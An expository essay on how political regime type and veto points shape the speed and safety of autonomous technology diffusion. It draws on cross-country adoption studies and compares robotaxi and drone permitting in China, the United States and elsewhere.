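# How political regime type shapes the speed and safety of autonomous technology diffusion

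## What is being compared: regimes, the spread of technology, and safety

Autonomous technologies are machines and software that act without a person directing each step, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and programs that decide benefit claims. Governments set the rules for their use, and governments differ in how they make those rules. A country's regime type is how its rulers come to power and what constrains them afterwards. It may affect how fast autonomous technologies spread and how much harm they do as they spread.

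In April 2026 China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, weeks after more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stalled in the streets of Wuhan (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The United States has no national operating licence to suspend and no national law written for such cars. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would be the first federal statute dedicated to their safety (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (Aued, October 2026) still described cities and states as filling the gap.

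SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human attention within a defined area or set of conditions. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle that carries paying passengers.

### Two scales, not one

China and the United States differ both in how rulers gain and lose office and in how many people can stop a decision, so the contrast between them involves more than autocracy against democracy. A veto point is a person or body that must consent before a decision takes effect. In a centralised government, which may be democratic, few bodies can block a decision once its leaders have made it. In a pluralist government, courts, legislatures, local governments, the press and organised groups can each delay or change it.

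| Country | How rulers come to power | Who can block a national decision |
|---|---|---|
| China | One party, no competitive national elections | Few bodies outside the party leadership |
| United Arab Emirates | Hereditary rulers of seven emirates | Few people outside the ruling families |
| Singapore | Elections that the same party has won since 1959 | Few bodies: one chamber, no provinces |
| United Kingdom | Competitive elections | Few bodies between elections: a Commons majority usually prevails |
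| United States | Competitive elections | Two chambers, a president, courts and, on many matters, states |

China does not fit its row neatly, because its cities do much of the regulating. The Shanghai government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025) records that Shanghai introduced its own road-test rules in March 2018, the second Chinese city to do so after Beijing. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports that Shenzhen passed the first major revision to its own autonomous-vehicle law in May 2026. A company therefore has to deal with many authorities, and can do well in one city and badly in the next. But the cities' power is delegated, and does not let them veto national decisions. When the ministries wanted a pause, new licences stopped. Permits came back gradually, in some cities first, and only after an industry-wide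 review had ended, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

American states hold powers that the national government did not grant them. In November 2026, a California regulator barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026).

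Researchers usually measure regime type with an index, and the choice of index matters more than it may seem. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand country experts specific questions, for instance whether the government complies with court rulings. A statistical model then adjusts for the fact that some experts mark more harshly than others. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers suffrage, clean elections, elected officials, and freedom of association and expression. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds a component for individual liberties and for checks by courts and legislatures. If E is the electoral score and C the added component, the formula is

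Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 E^1.585 + 0.25 C + 0.5 (E^1.585 × C)

Half the weight is on the product of E and C, so strong elections cannot fully make up for weak courts. A country with E = 0.8 and C = 0.4 scores about 0.42, well below the simple average of 0.6.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, publishes a Democracy Index based on 60 questions in five categories: elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, participation, political culture, and civil liberties. Its analysts answer most of the questions, and opinion surveys supply some of the rest. Each category is scored from 0 to 10, and the index is the average of the five scores, adjusted for a few critical questions. Countries above 8 count as full democracies, and countries at 4 or below count as authoritarian. Indices can differ widely on the same country, such as Singapore, which recent EIU editions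 have called a flawed democracy and V-Dem's researchers have classified as an electoral autocracy.

The liberal index includes checks by courts and legislatures, which are veto points, so a "democracy effect" found with it might be an effect of veto points. Polity, an older index, has the same problem because it counts constraints on the chief executive. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest studies of technology adoption so far, used Polity to sort countries into democracies and non-democracies. V-Dem's electoral index isolates the first scale better. For the second, the political scientist Witold Henisz built an index of political constraints, which accounts for how many branches of government hold a veto and how far their party loyalties line up.

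The EIU index also partly measures state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides, because one of its questions concerns whether the civil service can carry out policy. State capacity can be high or low under any regime. A ministry may approve drone deliveries in a week but lack the staff to manage the airspace, so the quick decision does not speed up the technology's spread. State capacity also tends to rise with wealth, and Greene and colleagues found the two so strongly correlated that they kept them out of the same regression. It is therefore hard to attribute an outcome to regime type when a rich, competent state might have achieved it under either type of regime. Industry matters too. The Star attributes part of the Chinese robotaxi companies' strength abroad to low costs and fast production from the country's electric-vehicle supply chain.

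Comparing China with the United States therefore varies several things at once. The United Kingdom and the United States make a better pair for studying veto points, because both are rich and hold competitive elections. It is harder to find a pair for the opposite test, with similar veto points but different elections. Singapore and the UAE might work, if one accepts the EIU's view of Singapore.

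### Measuring the spread of a technology

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to wide use. Adoption typically starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the market fills, which gives an S-shaped curve. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here y(t) is the level of use in year t, L is the ceiling that use approaches, t0 is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Since k is hard to interpret, researchers often convert it into the number of years use takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

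A logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling when 1 + e^(-k(t - t0)) = 10, so e^(-k(t - t0)) = 9 and t = t0 - ln(9)/k. It reaches 90% when the same expression equals 10/9, so the exponential term is 1/9 and t = t0 + ln(9)/k. The time between the two is 2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k. Greene and colleagues report a median steepness of k = 0.16 in their data, which gives about 27.5 years. Doubling k would halve the time.

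Steepness can mislead because it is relative to the ceiling and doesn't measure the final level of use. Suppose robotaxis in one country go from 10% to 90% of their final use in five years and then settle at 1% of all trips, while in another they take twenty years and settle at 40%. The first country has k = 0.88 and the second k = 0.22, yet most people would say the second had adopted robotaxis more thoroughly. Steepness also doesn't depend on the starting date, so a country can begin ten years late and still have the steeper curve.

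The logistic curve is nearly useless for a very young technology. Long before t0, the formula reduces to roughly L e^(k(t - t0)), or exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint then enter only through L e^(-k t0), so no amount of early data can separate them. Robotaxis are probably still at this stage in most places, so the statistical evidence on diffusion speed comes from older technologies. Comparisons of robotaxis and drones have to rely on dates, fleet sizes and trips.

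Permission, first use and wide use are separate events, so the choice of date affects how fast diffusion appears. According to the Shanghai government's timeline, the city issued plates for tests on a 5.6-kilometre stretch of road in March 2018 and demonstration licences in 2019. Connected taxis began demonstration operations in 2023. Passengers could book driverless taxis in pilot areas only after four companies received licences in July 2024, and the city issued its first demonstration operating permits in July 2025. None of these steps amounts to wide use. More than seven years separate the first from the last, so whether Shanghai was quick depends a great deal on which one counts as "approval".

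Governments can also use permits to limit growth long after the first approval. According to The Star, China's permit freeze kept companies from adding cars to existing fleets and from entering new cities. A regime that approves a technology early may therefore still slow its spread later, which a comparison of first-approval dates would miss.

### Measuring safety

Safety is measured by harm per unit of use, such as injuries per million kilometres driven or wrongful refusals per thousand benefit claims. Counts alone mislead because they leave out the amount of use. Ten injuries over 20 million kilometres is a rate of 0.5 per million, while four injuries over 2 million kilometres is a rate of 2 per million. The second rate is four times as high, though the ten injuries will probably attract more attention.

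Total harm is the rate of harm per unit of use multiplied by the amount of use. A country that deploys quickly may therefore have safer vehicles but more injuries, and its government may face more public outcry. Whether quick deployment was a mistake also depends on what the vehicles replaced, since human drivers injure people too.

The rate depends on an accurate count of incidents, but only some are recorded. If one government learns of half the crashes on its roads and another learns of nearly all, the first country's vehicles will appear safer. The rate also depends on which harms are counted. The Wuhan stoppage stranded passengers and blocked traffic, and an injury count would miss both.

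### Why regime type might matter

The standard argument that centralised governments move faster comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy, so a change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the current policy. Adding a veto player can narrow the range of changes that could pass but never widen it, and the range tends to narrow as the players' views move apart. Policy is therefore harder to change where there are many veto players who disagree.

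For autonomous vehicles, this implies faster approval under centralised governments only if the policy already in force is a ban. Where the law leaves companies free to operate, people who want restrictions have to get past every veto point, so pluralism protects the new technology. Congress shows how hard existing policy is to change. Earlier federal bills failed, and the current SELF DRIVE Act, the third of that name, would override state and local bans, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. Change is harder still because one House committee handles the operation of commercial vehicles and another handles vehicle design and safety standards. By June 2026 the second had passed part of its share of a large transport bill without any major provisions on autonomous vehicles, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026)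 noted. States therefore remain free to ban or welcome the cars, with no dedicated federal law in place.

A related argument is that a ruler who does not need taxi drivers' votes can let robotaxis take their jobs. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, a 2024 opinion article, argues more broadly that authoritarian states have an advantage in artificial intelligence. It credits the success of China and the UAE to surveillance, which creates demand for the technology, to lenient enforcement of data and copyright law, and to the state's ability to direct money through public companies and sovereign wealth funds. It concludes that a democracy cannot replicate the UAE's approach. That conclusion seems too strong, because democracies also own companies and run investment funds, and a centralised democracy could coordinate them much as the UAE does. The argument is stronger for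 surveillance, because free elections make it harder for a state to monitor people without effective objection. Autocrats also do not reliably ignore people who lose out from new technology. Chinese regulators froze approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm the public after Wuhan residents protested over robotaxis and taxi jobs, The Star reports.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's "Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective" (2006) makes a different prediction. In its model, a new technology raises output, which benefits a ruler who can tax it, but it also disrupts existing advantages, which makes a rival more likely to replace the ruler. The ruler blocks the technology when the second effect outweighs the first. Rulers facing strong competition do not block, because they would probably lose office if they held the country back. Deeply entrenched rulers do not block either,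 because little threatens them. Rulers between these extremes do block, because they can keep office through stagnation but could lose it if they allowed change. An external threat weakens the motive to block, since a backward country may lose to its neighbours.

On this account, how quickly an autocracy adopts a technology depends largely on how the technology affects its hold on power. Robotaxis hardly threaten that hold and facial recognition strengthens it, so an autocracy would probably adopt both quickly. It would probably be slower to adopt a messaging service that the police cannot read, which may weaken it. Any general ranking of regimes by speed therefore looks doubtful.

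The main argument about safety comes from the economist Amartya Sen's work on famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen observed that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Sen's explanation was that elections give rulers an incentive to prevent disasters, and a free press warns them in time. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A city official whose career depends on a successful robotaxi pilot has a similar motive to play down its failures.

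It is unclear how far the analogy holds. Crop reports passed through a long chain of frightened officials, whereas anyone with a phone can film a robotaxi stalled at a junction, and its operator has the logs. Senior officials may also know more than has been made public. By late July 2026 neither Baidu, whose cars had stalled in Wuhan, nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Star, but the authorities had investigated and may well have known it. In that case, Baidu's competitors, foreign regulators and the passengers would lack the information.

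## What data across countries show about regime type and speed of adoption

On average, technologies have spread faster in democracies than in other countries, but this doesn't hold reliably for individual technologies, and it is unclear how much of the difference is caused by regime type. The evidence comes from older technologies such as telephones, vaccines and the internet, and from some newer work on armed drones and AI.

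### The broadest comparison

Greene and colleagues used the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset, which records the yearly use of technologies such as canals, washing machines and podcasts. They started with 5,990 national series, each with at least ten data points, covering 130 technologies in 228 countries. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and used its steepness, k, to measure the speed of adoption. They kept only the 1,750 series (29%) for which k was from 0 to 1 and the curve explained at least 95% of the variation (R² of 0.95 or more). The journal released the paper before editing it, and one passage gives different counts, 1,555 out of 5,599.

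For each series, Greene and colleagues classed the country as a democracy or a non-democracy by its most common status between the first year of data and the midpoint of the curve. The median k was 0.21 across 606 series from democracies and 0.14 across 935 series from non-democracies. At those medians, a technology takes about 21 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final use in democracies and about 31 years in non-democracies. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the two groups overlap considerably. A quarter of the series in each group had a k of about 0.10 or less, so the democratic advantage came from the faster technologies.

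The overall pattern also did not hold consistently when Greene and colleagues compared one category of technology at a time, and most differences were not statistically significant. Of the two categories they singled out, appliances spread faster in non-democracies and energy supply spread faster in democracies. The manuscript prints p > 0.05 for both, which would make neither significant, but this may be a misprint. Even within these categories, some individual technologies went against the pattern, and others had too few series for one regime type to allow a comparison.

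Part of the overall gap may arise because the series for democracies and for other regimes cover different technologies and periods. Technologies that reached the market later spread faster. k rises by about 0.002 for each later launch year, and launch year alone explains 27% of the variation. Democracies have also become more common over time. The mean k was 0.28 in democracies and 0.20 elsewhere, so a forty-year difference in average launch date would produce the whole gap, and a ten-year difference would produce a quarter of it.

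State capacity explains adoption speed little better than regime type does. Alone, it accounts for about 2% of the variation. In one test, its effect disappeared when Greene and colleagues controlled for regime type. In another, which also controlled for the technology's size and price, each extra point on a state capacity index was associated with a 0.03 increase in k. They concluded that neither regime type nor state capacity shows a robust trend across the dataset. No combination of country and technology traits that they tried explained more than 32% of the variation.

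The type of technology matters more for adoption speed than the type of government. Median k was 0.26 (about 17 years) for digital technologies, 0.12 (about 37 years) for transport and 0.08 (about 55 years) for infrastructure. Knowing whether robotaxis will spread like software or like vehicles would probably help a forecaster more than knowing a country's regime type.

*Do political regimes matter for technology diffusion?* (Okada and Samreth, 2020) also found an uneven pattern across 104 technologies in 137 countries between 1901 and 2000. Democracy was associated with greater diffusion of health and agricultural technologies, but the study found no such association for infrastructure, general technologies or those specific to other sectors. One plausible reason is that governments often hand out vaccines and support farmers directly, and elected governments want the votes of the many people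 who benefit. But the association may partly reflect rising incomes, since many countries became both richer and more democratic over the century. The lack of an association elsewhere is also hard to interpret, because effects within a broad category such as general technologies could cancel out.

### Countries that changed regime

*Trade liberalization, democratization, and technology adoption* (Cervellati, Naghavi and Toubal, 2018) examines countries that democratised or opened to trade between 1980 and 2000, using data on 83 technologies in 104 countries. Its difference-in-differences method compares how much the use of a technology rose after a country's change with how much it rose over the same years in countries that made no such change. This removes the effects of permanent country traits, such as geography, and of anything that affected all countries in a given year.

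Neither democratisation nor opening to trade had a detectable effect alone, but the two together did. The table gives the estimates from the fullest version of the analysis, which also adjusts for population, income and each technology's worldwide trend. The percentages are converted from the published coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale.

| Use of a technology, compared with a closed autocracy | Autocracy | Democracy |
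|---|---|---|
| Closed to trade | (baseline) | 2% lower, statistically no different |
| Open to trade | 13% lower | 7% higher |

An open autocracy that democratises therefore raises its use of technology by about 23%, while a closed one sees no measurable gain. Cervellati and colleagues estimate that opening and democratising together raise it by 7% to 15%. The lower figure seems safer, because the coefficients in their simplest version add up to only about 6%.

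In their model, who loses from new technology depends on whether the economy is open to trade. An elite earns its income from a traditional sector such as farming, and the new technology raises productivity in manufacturing. In a closed economy, better technology pushes less skilled workers into the traditional sector. Wages there fall, which benefits the elite, but the workers who lose may vote against the technology if there are enough of them. In an open economy, world markets fix prices, so better technology draws workers into manufacturing. Wages rise in both sectors, so all workers gain and the elite loses. Democratisation then helps adoption because it gives the decision to the workers.

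The model doesn't fit autonomous vehicles well, because taxi drivers would lose from robotaxis whether or not their country trades. Its more general idea, that a vote speeds up the adoption of technology only if most voters expect to benefit, seems more likely to apply.

The estimates from Cervellati and colleagues call for caution. The main ones leave out countries that were already open democracies in 1980, including the United States, so they describe countries in transition, though adding such countries back gave similar results. The sample has about 60 openings to trade, roughly 40% of them in autocracies, so the figure for open autocracies depends on some two dozen cases. The method also compares late reformers with countries that reformed earlier, which the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 can bias the result when the effect of a reform changes over time. Cervellati and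 colleagues measured the amount of use, while Greene and colleagues measured the steepness of the adoption curve, so the two studies could disagree without either being wrong.

### The internet and armed drones

The internet is the best-known case of democracies leading in the adoption of a technology. *The Digital Divide* (Milner, 2006) covers 184 countries from 1991 to 2001. It counts a country as democratic if it scored 6 or more on the Polity scale, which runs from -10 to 10. In 2000, an average of 12% of people were online in democracies, compared with 2% in autocracies. Democracies tended to be richer, so Milner also compared countries within income groups.

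| Income group | Share of people online in 2000, democracies | Share of people online in 2000, autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 6% | 2% |
| High | nearly 30% | 17% |

Milner used data for a decade and found that democracies still led in adoption after adjusting for economic and other factors, though their lead was small among the poorest countries. Pippa Norris's 2001 study, which Milner discusses, had used a single year's data and found that the effect of democracy became insignificant after adjusting for socioeconomic factors.

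Milner argued that autocrats had both more reason and more power to hold the internet back. The internet gave people uncensored information and made opposition easier to organise, and rulers who did not depend on broad public support could restrict it with less political risk. But autocrats also wanted the economic growth it promised, so many eventually filtered the internet rather than keeping people off it. Saudi Arabia had less than 1% of its population online in 2000 and now has nearly everyone online. The democratic lead in 2000 was at least partly a matter of timing, since the data end when most countries were still in the early stages of adoption.

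In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. An analysis that looked only for a steady rise or fall along the regime scale could miss this pattern. They also found that a country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated drones.

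A follow-up study using data for 1994 to 2019 reached a different result. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, found that regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, but that non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones from 2011 onwards. They attribute this change to China, which began exporting armed drones and so eased supply mainly for non-democracies. Much of the difference in the later years therefore came from who was willing to sell to each type of regime, and it doesn't show that autocracies are naturally quicker to adopt drones.

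These studies examine whether a state acquires a weapon and provide little evidence on how widely the state then uses it. The government is also the buyer, so it needs no operating permit from a city or transport regulator.

### Artificial intelligence

Most cross-country research on AI is about trade. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan (2022) tested the common claim that authoritarian countries import AI from China and democracies import it from the United States. Using three datasets, they found that both exporters sell to both kinds of country. Regime type did not explain China's exports but helped explain American ones, which went to a smaller group of wealthy buyers. GDP per capita and military spending were among the strongest predictors of American sales.

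Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, disagree in part with Unver and Ertan. They found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China, but found no such bias in AI imports from the United States. Some of the disagreement is probably because Unver and Ertan looked at AI more broadly. The difference in products can't explain all of it, though, since Unver and Ertan also reported that more countries buy surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China. Neither paper measures how fast a country goes from its first purchase to wide use, so both are weak evidence about speed.

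Figures on actual use exist for generative AI, which produces text and images. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used it, and 60.9% in Singapore, according to The Scaffold's *24th place*, a newsletter article. The United States came 24th, at 28.3%. The top two countries have centralised governments, but Ireland, Spain and Belgium also ranked above the United States, so the ranking doesn't closely follow regime type. Population size may matter more. *Technological progress at national level*, a 2025 study of 27 technology datasets, found that adoption speed falls with population and rises with economic growth. Where generative AI is legal, people can also sign up on their phones with little need for official permission.

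### Why the averages are hard to interpret

Wealth is the most obvious rival explanation, because rich countries can afford new technology sooner and are more often democracies. Researchers usually adjust for income, but if democracy makes countries richer and wealth speeds up adoption, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. Economists disagree about whether democracy raises income. Estimates of democracy's effect may therefore be too high without the adjustment and too low with it.

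Looking only at changes within each country avoids some of this, but regimes change slowly. In *Democracy's limited impact on innovation*, Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024) found no significant link between democracy and innovation in 61 developing countries from 2013 to 2020. They measured the output of new ideas and products, not adoption. Eight years is also a short time for democracy scores to change, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

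Few autocracies have been at the technological frontier, so there is little to compare there. The HATCH dataset has series for 120 technologies from the United States but only 23 from the median country, and 42 of the technologies have data from a single country. Many autocracies in such data adopted technologies that others had already tested, which can make them look fast. *Technological progress at national level* found that early adopters often have slower diffusion, while followers gain from imitation and lower risk. An autocracy's record as a follower may therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle a technology that nobody has yet deployed widely. China is now a leader in robotaxis and drones, but its record alone cannot show how autocracies in general adopt new technologies.

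Adoption data tend to leave out technologies that failed, a problem known as survivorship bias. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that their data favour technologies that succeeded commercially. For example, HATCH includes genetically modified herbicide-tolerant soybeans and insect-resistant maize, which American farmers took up quickly from 1996. Most European Union countries grow neither, so they have no adoption curve to fit, and their refusal does not count as slow adoption. If one government allowed ten technologies, which spread at an average k of 0.15, and another blocked six of them while the remaining four spread at 0.25, a study of adoption curves would rank the second government as faster.

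Technology may also affect regime type. Phones and the internet help people organise against a government, and the growth that new technology brings may change what citizens demand. Cervellati and colleagues argue that the spread of any single technology is unlikely to decide when a country democratises, which is convincing for microwave ovens but less so for phones. They add that an outside factor could produce their result only if it pushed adoption in opposite directions under different trade regimes, which rules out many simple alternative explanations.

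*Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, which covers 2010 to 2020, found that Chinese AI exports were not associated with democratic backsliding among importers, despite the usual worry that imported AI makes governments more authoritarian. It also found that the turn towards autocracy that people attribute to Chinese AI appears among importers of American AI too. One possible reading is that governments already tightening their control buy AI from whoever will supply it, in which case the purchases result from the change in regime rather than cause it.

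### Technologies that need continuing permission

A farmer who buys a tractor rarely needs a regulator's consent to keep using it, and nobody has to approve the next farmer's purchase. The curve for tractors mostly reflects how quickly farmers wanted them and could afford them. A robotaxi company needs permission to test, to charge passengers, to add cars and to enter another city, and an authority can withdraw it at any point. The number of cars in use is then roughly

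use(t) = min(D(t), P(t))

where D(t) is the number of cars that companies would run in year t if nobody stopped them, and P(t) is the number that the authorities allow. For tractors P is practically unlimited, so use follows D. For robotaxis P is often the smaller number, and it can fall as well as rise.

Suppose demand (D) starts at 1,000 cars and doubles each year, while the authorities allow 1,500 cars for the first three years and 10,000 from the fourth. The number of cars in use over the four years is then 1,000, 1,500, 1,500 and 8,000. A smooth S-curve fits this series badly, and Greene and colleagues dropped series that fitted badly. Their method is reasonable for comparing ordinary technologies, but it would tend to discard cases in which a government stopped and restarted a technology, which are the ones that matter most for autonomous vehicles.

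Permission also affects how much a country uses a technology after it arrives. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a 2026 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, found that countries now adopt new technologies sooner, but that the gap in how much they use them has widened, with some signs of narrowing for recent technologies. If robotaxis follow the older pattern, countries will differ more in how much people ride in them than in when they first license them.

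Nuclear power is probably a closer precedent than tractors or telephones, because a plant needs a licence to be built and to keep running. In 1974 France decided, without a parliamentary vote, to build reactors on a large scale, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, partly because of rising costs, weak growth in demand and long disputes over licences. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from how many people could object. But a study that sorts countries into democracies and non-democracies could not detect that influence, because France and the United States would be in the same group.

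## How self-driving cars and drones get permission to operate

A city can have only as many robotaxis as the authorities allow, so it matters which authorities decide and how many of them must agree. A company that wants to sell driverless rides generally needs permission for the car's design, for driving it without a human driver, for charging passengers, and for operating in a particular place. Sometimes one office grants several of these permissions, and sometimes the law already allows an activity without one.

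| Place | Car design | Driving with no human | Charging passengers | Can the city refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, China | City departments for test cars, ministries for cars on general sale | City departments | City departments, within national limits | Yes, the city issues the permits |
| California | Company certifies that it meets federal standards | State motor vehicle department | State utilities commission | No, except at city-owned airports |
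| Arizona | As in California | Company files a statement with the state | State ride-hailing permit | No |
| Texas | As in California | State authorisation since 2026, based on the company's statement | State ride-hailing licence | No |
| United Kingdom, once its 2024 law is fully in force | National approval | National authorisation and an operator's licence | National permit | Yes, for taxi-like services |
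| Germany | Federal motor authority | Federal motor authority, plus a state authority for the area | Passenger transport licence | No, but the state consults it |
| Abu Dhabi | Federal and emirate authorities | Federal and emirate authorities | Emirate transport regulator | The emirate itself regulates |

### China: national limits and city permits

China's ministries of industry, public security and transport issued joint rules on testing and demonstrations in 2021. A company applies to the local offices responsible for those three subjects, which decide together, and the police then issue temporary number plates. Before a car may carry passengers in a demonstration, it must have driven itself for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres in the area concerned. For commercial service, transport ministry guidelines from December 2023 let a company replace the safety worker in a fully automated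 taxi with a remote one only in areas where the city government agrees, and one remote worker may cover at most three cars.

A company usually starts with road tests, then carries passengers in demonstrations, then runs a paid demonstration service, and finally removes the safety driver. Cities name and divide these stages differently, so a permit in one city may allow much less than a permit in another.

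XPENG, an electric-car maker based in Guangzhou, received a permit in October 2026 to run demonstration robotaxis throughout the city, according to Monika's *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (2026). Since the start of the year, XPENG had finished road tests, begun producing the car, let employees ride in it, and passed a test with remote supervision and no safety driver in the front seat, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). It had also completed just over 2,000 internal trips. The permit allows XPENG to charge passengers, and the industry regards it as the last major test before full commercial approval, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

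XPENG went from road test to paid service in Guangzhou in less than a year, but the service is still small. Passengers need an invitation code, and XPENG doesn't plan to offer rides without safety drivers until 2027. XPENG also develops and builds the car in Guangzhou, which gives the city an interest in approving it, though the company's speed alone doesn't show that the city favoured it.

Momenta, which makes self-driving software, announced on 21 July 2026 that it had obtained a road-test licence in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). It was already testing in Shanghai, Suzhou and Wuxi, but needed separate permission from Shenzhen. Shenzhen had recently revised its rules to sort roads into tiers and encourage tests with nobody in the car. The licence came as the national permit freeze was ending, and *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier,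 2026) also links the two.

A company operating in one Chinese city deals with three departments, which answer to the same city leadership and are unlikely to block each other for long. The burden is having to apply again in each new city. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has done so in about 20 Chinese cities, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

### The United States: fifty sets of rules

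In the United States, federal law regulates the vehicle and leaves the rest, including the operation of robotaxi services, to the states. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals needs no federal approval. A company that wants to remove them needs an exemption, which the law caps at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer.

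California divides the decision between two agencies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a car may drive itself on public roads, and must be satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A company that wants to cover a larger area has to apply again. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company may charge for driverless rides. It reviews the company's passenger safety plan, including how riders reach a human, what happens if someone threatens them, and how the service works for passengers with disabilities.

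California began permitting driverless tests in April 2018. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, received the first permit that October (Hawkins, 2018) and limited its tests to Mountain View and four neighbouring towns. It won approval for paid driverless rides in San Francisco almost five years later. Three more approvals followed, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of all four.

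| What Waymo asked the CPUC for | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

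Waymo's first request went to a vote of the commissioners. Staff can approve later requests that fall within what the commission has already authorised, which probably explains why the second and third took less than two months. The fourth had the same legal status but took over six months. Staff waited 93 days before asking Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during large disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks, and approval took another three months. Waymo had also waited 68 days after the DMV's approval to file the fourth request, compared with eight or nine days for the previous two. The number of agencies involved is therefore a poor predictor of how long the process takes.

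The CPUC declined to give cities a veto over permits because it did not want rules to vary from city to city. In 2026, its staff set aside a San Diego transit agency's request for a local say. Airports are an exception, since a city that owns one can refuse access to the airport's roads. Waymo needed a separate permit to serve San Francisco's airport, and got it in September 2025.

In a 2015 executive order, Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars, and a second order in 2018 let them operate without a human driver. To do so, a company must declare in writing that the car meets federal standards or has an exemption, can obey traffic laws, and can bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. The state does not test these claims before the car goes on the road. Waymo got its Arizona ride-hailing permit in January 2018, about two weeks after applying. State law stops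 cities from requiring their own ride-hailing licences.

In 2017, the Texas legislature allowed driverless cars that met a few conditions, required no permit, and barred cities from regulating them. A 2025 law moved Texas a little towards California's approach by requiring commercial operators to get an authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, which can suspend it. The requirement took effect in 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported the change after Waymo cars in the city had tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and driven into floodwater.

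Illinois is among the states further behind. In October, Malevska (2026) reported in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated* that lawmakers there might revisit a bill to test self-driving vehicles.

California did not allow driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds on its roads until 2026, when the trucking company Aurora was already running them in Texas. The change was part of what a California State Assembly briefing calls the most significant update to the state's rules since 2018. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records three rounds of public comment on the update, the first starting in April 2025 and the last ending in February 2026. Aurora welcomed the new rules, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). Truck rules remain contested elsewhere, and *Autonomous truck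 deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as states drafted them.

### Where federal law stands

At the start of December 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act had still not become law. The bill would limit what states and cities can regulate, require companies to document why their vehicles are safe, and raise the cap on exemptions from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year. In February, a House subcommittee sent it to the full committee by 12 votes to 11, according to the Congress Docket tracker. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against that draft, though she said she expected both parties to agree on a law in the end (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). An undated tracker page, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse if it does not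 pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

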